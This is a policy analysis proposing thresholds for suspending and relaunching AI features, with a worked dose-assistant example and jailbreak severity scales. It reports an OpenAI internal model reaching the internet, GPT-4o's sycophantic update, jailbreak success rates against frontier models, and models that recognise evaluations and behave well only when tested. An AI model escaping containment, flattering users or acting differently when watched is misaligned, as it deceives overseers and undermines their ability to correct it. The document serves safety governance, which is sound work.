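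In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out its safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. It is unclear whether both mechanisms were in place by 1 October. The automatic stop directly addresses the failure of 20 September. For other alarms, somebody must first decide to give the order, which may take much longer than 35 seconds.

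### Time away and evidence for return

Apple's news summaries were off for eight months and Gemini's pictures of people for six, while OpenAI resumed work on its most capable models, which were more dangerous, after 11 days. Commercial value probably explains much of the difference. A company loses little by leaving out news summaries, but each week without its best model helps its competitors. This is a legitimate reason to take longer over repairing a minor feature, but it does not justify bringing back a more dangerous system on weaker evidence.

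Few of the companies published any measure of how well their repairs worked, though Anthropic did publish a figure for Fable 5's new classifier. Without error rates from before and after a repair, outsiders have to infer success from the absence of new complaints.

These are also only the withdrawals that became public. OpenAI had not planned to announce its April update to GPT-4o, because it expected the change to be subtle. If users had not complained so loudly, the company could have reversed the update without announcing it, and other developers have probably made similar unannounced reversals.

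| Case and trigger | Time from warning to action | Measure | Time away | Basis for return | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023: data leak and privacy concerns | 10 days after the leak | National block | 4 weeks | Compliance with published conditions | Whether the age question kept children out |
| Gemini, 2024: false historical pictures | 1 to 2 days | No pictures of people | 6 months | New image model and limits | Error rate |
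| Apple, 2025: false news summaries | 8 weeks | Suspension for news apps | 8 months | User choice and a warning | Error rate |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025: flattery | 3 to 4 days after release | Rollback | Not restored | None | Sycophancy before and after |
| GPT-4o, August 2025: replacement by GPT-5 | No safety warning | Removal from ChatGPT | Days | Users' protests | How many users were dependent on it |
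| Grok, 2026: sexualised images | About 2 weeks | National blocks | 1 to 3 weeks | Promises to governments | Tests of the new limits |
| Claude Fable 5, 2026: jailbreak | 1 day | Shutdown after a US order | 18 days | New classifier, government tests and wider promises | The government's risk evaluation |
| OpenAI's internal models, 2026: escape to the internet | Under 3 hours for the first run, days for the rest | Pause in training and internal use | 11 days | Repairs and simulated attacks | Independent verification |

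## Evidence thresholds for suspending and relaunching an AI feature

AI companies have written more rules for releasing a capability than for withdrawing or restoring one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of five leading developers sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

The thresholds below are a proposal that no government or company has adopted. They draw on experience with medicines, cars and earlier AI withdrawals, but the exact numbers of days and reports are judgments that a company should adjust to its product.

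### When to suspend

| Harm | Evidence needed | Action | First review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: death, serious injury, or large damage that nobody can reverse | One credible report that a tester has reproduced | Suspend at once | After 3 days |
| Serious: real losses that people can recover from, such as a wrongly refused benefit | Similar reports from at least three unconnected users, or a failure rate clearly above the previous version's | Restrict to users or tasks that the fault does not reach | After 30 days |
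| Minor: errors that users notice and correct | Any confirmed fault | Repair while the feature stays in use | After 90 days |

A report is credible if it contains enough detail for someone to check it, whoever sent it. To reproduce it, a tester has to get the same failure from the same version of the feature. This usually takes hours with a hosted model, so requiring it causes little delay, and it screens out typing errors and malicious reports. When the harm is severe, one reproduced report is enough to suspend the feature, because the threshold formula then justifies suspension even at a low probability of a fault.

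If the suspected harm is a catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon, the company should suspend the capability on a credible report alone and try to reproduce the reported behavior afterwards. Testers can do this without designing a weapon. One trigger O'Brien and colleagues suggest is a user designing a harmless biological agent that requires the same abilities to design as a dangerous one.

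Some severe harms don't appear in a single answer. A company can't reproduce a suicide that its chatbot may have encouraged, but it can check whether the chatbot encourages self-harm in similar conversations. If it does, the company has reproduced the reported behavior. If losing the feature would endanger some users, the company should exempt them from the suspension where it can, as the phenformin order did.

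At the review, a suspension or restriction lapses unless the company can show that the fault still occurs in offline tests, or that a test with a fixed end date will settle the matter. Each renewal lasts 30 days at most. Without offline tests, an unrepaired feature could return simply because time had run out. If the fault is considered minor, someone who knows how people use the feature can check at the review that it really is, which nobody at General Motors did for the ignition switch.

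One person on duty should be able to suspend a feature without asking anyone. O'Brien and colleagues point to Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work, and to Amazon's support staff, who can stop the sale of a product after reports of defects. Relaunch should need a second person's agreement. The published documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined name someone who can widen a deployment but no one who can suspend it.

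Automatic triggers can act faster than a person, but staff soon ignore an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. Such triggers suit measures that are easy to reverse, such as blocking one kind of answer.

### Conditions for relaunch

A feature that the company suspended for severe harm should return only when it meets all five of these conditions:

| Condition | Voluntary withdrawal | Mandated withdrawal |
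|---|---|---|
| Known or bounded cause | The company explains the fault, or shows where it occurs and where it does not | The authority can also examine the logs itself |
| Tested repair | People outside the company test it | The authority approves the testers |
| Monitoring | It would have caught the first failure, and alarms lead to action | The authority also receives the alarms |
| Staged return | The company fixes the stopping rules beforehand | The authority agrees to the stopping rules |
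| Published account | The company publishes the cause, the tests and the results | The authority also publishes its evidence and reasons |

For serious harm, the testers may come from another team in the same company. The usual release tests are enough for a minor fault.

Developers often can't say why a model fails, so the proposal lets them relaunch a feature if they can bound the risk of failure. The drug natalizumab returned to the market because researchers had measured its risk, although they could not predict which patients it would harm.

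Testers have to check that the repair works and that it hasn't caused new faults. In the jailbreak scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company obtains a copy of the leaked rival model that the attackers used, trains its defences against it, and only then tests its own model and restores service. If the company rolls back to an older version instead, testers have to check that version for the fault too, because it may have the same one.

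The company can test the new monitoring system by replaying logs from before the withdrawal and counting how many of the bad answers it flags. The company should also rehearse how it responds to alerts, the step that failed when OpenAI's model reached the internet.

In a staged return, the company restores the feature to a small group, then to larger ones. It has to write down beforehand which results would end a stage, because it will be tempted to explain away a failure once customers are back. Drug trials work similarly. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused Covid-19 trials when participants fell ill. An independent safety board investigates each case and recommends restarting the trial, keeping it stopped, or restarting it slowly with more testing.

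The published account should give failure rates before and after the repair, the number of tests, and every run that failed. It can leave out anything that would help an attacker. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for example, reports methods and findings but reserves the exact attack prompts for authorised auditors and trusted researchers.

A strong result on one condition should not make up for failing another. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a similar rule for a certificate that AI systems would need in high-risk settings. A system would have to pass on each of five dimensions, and in safety-critical uses even the lower end of each confidence interval would have to pass. The scheme includes grounds for revoking a certificate but no conditions for restoring one.

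When an authority has ordered the withdrawal, it should state the conditions for return in the order and limit them to the danger that justified the order. Several of the promises that accompanied Fable 5's return would have failed that test. The authority should also have to renew the order on evidence. If its evidence does not support the order, the feature should return immediately and without conditions, because there is no fault to repair. If the company has misled officials, as Cruise did, the officials need data that doesn't pass through the company.

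Officials could also do their own testing. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, proposed that the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, set up a permanent process for assessing jailbreaks. They would reproduce each reported attack and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and rate the attack's severity. These tests would also show whether an order should cover more than one company.

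### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a repaired feature gives a dangerous answer with probability r each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − r)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with a clean result is the one at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − r)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is about −r, so the solution is roughly r = 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests.

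Showing that a feature fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. If people use the feature 10 million times a day, that rate still allows 100 failures a day, which would hardly matter if they were badly drawn pictures but would be a disaster if they were overdoses. To show that the feature will fail less than once a day, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure.

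A staged return can supply many trials. If 1% of users get this feature back, they will use it 300,000 times in three days. Those uses count as clean only if a person or a reliable program checks every answer.

The test is also harder to pass than it appears. A feature with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure. For a 90% chance, its rate would have to be about 1 in 2.8 million. A company can instead allow one failure, but it then needs about 474,000 tests to reach the same bound. It has to choose before testing starts, because a company that extends the test after each failure, or discards a bad run and begins again, can eventually pass with a feature that is not safe enough.

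Counting failures also doesn't show how severe they are. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes grading the worst action an AI agent takes when an attacker tries to hijack it. The highest grade covers chains of escalating actions, such as sending data to an outsider and then deleting the record. On one set of tests, a defence had an attack success rate of zero, yet the agent still took an action outside its proper scope. A company should therefore define failures by their consequences before counting them.

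### Attackers and models that recognise tests

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests resemble real use and that failures happen at random. Neither assumption holds when someone is attacking the system. Suppose one phrasing in a billion gets past a safety classifier. A test of 300,000 random requests will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker may find it and post it online, and then it will work for everyone who copies it.

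Measured safeguard failure rates under attack are far above 1 in 100,000. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes safety tests of new models, reported in November 2026 that a single jailbreak attempt seeking help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

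The effort an attack requires is a better measure. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that the time needed for some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI measured effort in dollars. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks. The relaunch test for a feature suspended over a jailbreak should therefore specify how much skilled effort the safeguards must withstand, in hours or dollars.

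Companies can automate some of the search for jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. The bounty pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and the company compared its method with the bounty on its biological weapons classifiers. Because the company ran the comparison itself, a relaunch after severe harm would still need testing by outside attackers.

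Two teams that search separately can also estimate how many holes remain. Suppose one finds ten and the other finds eight, with four in common. The second team found 40% of the first team's holes. If it also found 40% of all the holes, there are 20 in total and six remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

A different problem arises if the model recognises tests and behaves well whenever it does, because clean results are then weak evidence of how it behaves in use. If it recognises 90% of the 300,000 tests, only 30,000 provide any information, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The company does not know the real percentage, so it can't simply correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often than the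 company believes.

Whether a model can detect testing matters most for faults such as deception, because the model might behave differently during a test, and much less for faults such as misreading numbers. The best remedy is to test under conditions the model can't distinguish from ordinary work, for instance by replaying real requests or checking its answers during a staged relaunch.

### Grading jailbreaks

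Since every model has some jailbreaks, a company needs to know which ones justify a suspension. On 30 June 2026, the day before Fable 5 returned to the public, Anthropic proposed four criteria for the severity scale it was drafting with other companies:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique helps with.
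- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

A few days later Anthropic published a draft scale, based on these criteria, for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0. For any other jailbreak, assessors add its scores on the four criteria, and the total sets a minimum level. They may raise that level, for example if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

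Capability gain and breadth mainly indicate how much damage an attacker could do, while the other two criteria indicate how soon an attack is likely. Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. Adding the scores can reflect this product if each score is roughly logarithmic, as Anthropic intends the overall scale to be, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities behind them.

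In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's criteria, so the industry may be converging on a common scale.

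Anthropic's draft scale rates jailbreaks but does not set a level at which a company should withdraw a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promised in June only to start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it had confirmed the severity. Under this proposal, a company would suspend the affected ability at CJS-3 or CJS-4, restrict it to verified users at CJS-2, and repair lesser jailbreaks while the model stayed in use. The three-day suspension would apply to any credible report of a possible catastrophe until someone had scored it.

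The jailbreak Amazon reported in Fable 5 would score CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. Anthropic would then have fixed it while the model kept running. If the technique also worked on harder targets, which Anthropic's published tests did not rule out, the score could have been much higher. Three days would probably have been enough to determine whether it did.

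The scale rates a single jailbreak technique and helps a company decide how urgently to act. O'Brien and colleagues' "extremely high bar" applies later, when a company is considering bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, whichever technique exposed it. A new classifier might completely block a CJS-4 jailbreak, but the model would keep the ability that made the jailbreak dangerous, and another technique might expose it again.

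O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing, ideally involving outsiders, but don't say how high the bar should be. They would decommission a model if no robust repair exists. No developer can prove that a model has no remaining jailbreaks, so the bar can't require that. If a model could help an attacker cause a catastrophe, the company could reasonably be required to show that several independent safeguards would all have to fail first, that skilled outside attackers have failed to defeat the combined safeguards, and that it can cut off access quickly if the safeguards do fail. A company that can't show all this could still offer the model to a small group of verified users, or remove the dangerous ability through retraining.

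### The dose assistant from first report to relaunch

Suppose the dose assistant goes on sale on a Monday and hospitals ask it 4,000 questions a day about children. In 1% of these, the nurse types the child's weight in pounds without giving the unit. In half of those cases, the assistant reads the number as kilograms and recommends more than twice the right dose. That makes 20 dangerous answers a day. Nurses catch many of them, but some children die, and the average cost per dangerous answer is $100,000, which adds up to the $2 million a day in the earlier example.

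At nine on Thursday morning a hospital reports an overdose. As before, the report raises the probability of a fault to 9%. The company can learn much more within two hours, so it leaves the assistant on while engineers find the exchange in the logs and repeat the question 1,000 times. The assistant gives the dangerous dose 510 times. A pharmacist confirms that it could kill a child, and at eleven the duty officer suspends all dose answers. If the assistant had answered correctly every time, the company would have left it on and asked the hospital to check for a typing error.

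Hospitals return to the dosing table. The company also searches its logs for similar answers and warns the hospitals that received them, because some children may still be getting the wrong dose.

At Sunday's review the fault still occurs offline, so the company renews the suspension. By then the engineers know the cause, which greatly reduces the testing needed. Under the earlier threshold for return, the expected harm has to fall to $80,000 a day, 4% of its former level, so the error rate on questions about children has to fall from 1 in 200 to 1 in 5,000. Showing this with ordinary questions takes 15,000 tests without an error. But the fault occurs only in the 1% of questions that lack a unit, so an error rate of 1 in 50 on those questions is low enough, and 150 tests without an error can show it.

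The company retrains the assistant to ask for the unit when it is missing. Outside pharmacists test it on 150 questions without a unit, and then on 15,000 ordinary ones to check whether the retraining caused new errors. They find no dangerous answers.

For monitoring, the company adds a simple program that compares every dose with the maximum in the dosing table. The program takes the child's weight from the hospital's records, because relying on the assistant's reading would repeat the assistant's mistake. When engineers replay the logs from the first week, the program flags 63 of the 65 dangerous answers. Two alarms in one day now switch the assistant off automatically.

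Eleven days after the suspension, 5% of hospitals get the assistant back for three days and ask it roughly 600 questions about children. Pharmacists check every answer, and a single overdose caused by a misread weight would end the stage. If the repair had no effect, the chance of seeing no such overdose would be only 5%. Half the hospitals then use the assistant for two days, during which an automatic alarm would end the stage, before it returns to all of them. Longer stages would be hard to justify, because each day that only 5% of hospitals have the assistant costs the others $95,000.

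The company publishes the cause and the test results, and discloses that its monitoring missed two of the 65 dangerous answers. The episode costs about $1.5 million in users' lost time and $1.2 million in switching costs, which together are less than the cost of the fault over a day and a half.

### Objections

A company that knows the thresholds can try to stay just below them. It may classify a severe harm as merely serious, dispute the reports, or train its model on the tests it expects. Outsiders can make this harder if they can report faults openly and keep their tests private, as Gray Swan does. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* notes that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. It praises Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, which requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed the timing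 with the company. A rival could also send in false reports, but testers would be unable to reproduce them. Some gaming would remain, since the company would still control its own logs. Gaming would be easier without thresholds, because nobody could point to a rule the company had broken.

Comparing a model with its rivals can allow danger to build up over successive releases. Anthropic illustrates its scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. That makes sense for a flaw that defenders can already find and repair, but if the new baseline is a more dangerous set of AI models, each release can make the next one look harmless. If each new model is allowed to be 10% more dangerous than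 the strongest existing one, the danger could be about 2.6 times as great after ten releases.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question. One answer is to use two. A comparison with current rivals shows how much a suspension would achieve today, so it should determine how urgent it is to suspend. A fixed baseline, such as what an attacker could do with the tools available on a set date, should determine whether the company has to repair the fault at all. FAR.AI's leaderboard came with a minimum standard for safeguards, made up of defences developers already use. Such a standard can rise as defences improve, and a weak model doesn't lower it. If testers find that several models share a dangerous weakness, they should report it to all the developers rather than excuse each model because the others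 have the same weakness.

Fixed rules may also miss a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, as OpenAI's release tests missed sycophancy because none of them measured it. The proposal reduces this risk by defining its levels by the severity of the harm, whatever its cause. O'Brien and colleagues also want staff to be able to act when no preset threshold has been crossed, and to train for behaviour that nobody has yet identified. The duty officer should therefore be free to suspend a feature for three days on judgment alone, but after that the usual evidence is necessary. This works less well for harms that build up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot. Three days of tests will not show whether these harms are real, so the company may have to restrict the feature for the users most at risk while it runs a longer study.

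The most serious objection to the proposal is that strict conditions for relaunch will discourage companies from suspending anything. A company that expects outside tests and a published account may prefer to leave a doubtful feature on and repair it quietly. The conditions should therefore apply to any confirmed severe fault, whether or not the company suspended the feature, so that it can't avoid them by keeping the feature in use. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the suspension ends without any conditions, which keeps the expected cost of caution low. For the dose assistant, a ten-day delay from these conditions would cost users $1 million, but only if the fault is real. At a probability of 9%, the expected cost is $90,000.

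A company could still find a severe fault and tell nobody. Treating companies leniently when they report their own faults would help, as it does with pilots, and so would protecting staff who report faults. Neither will work if the company expects that nobody outside will find out, so the proposal depends on outside researchers being able to test deployed features and publish what they find.
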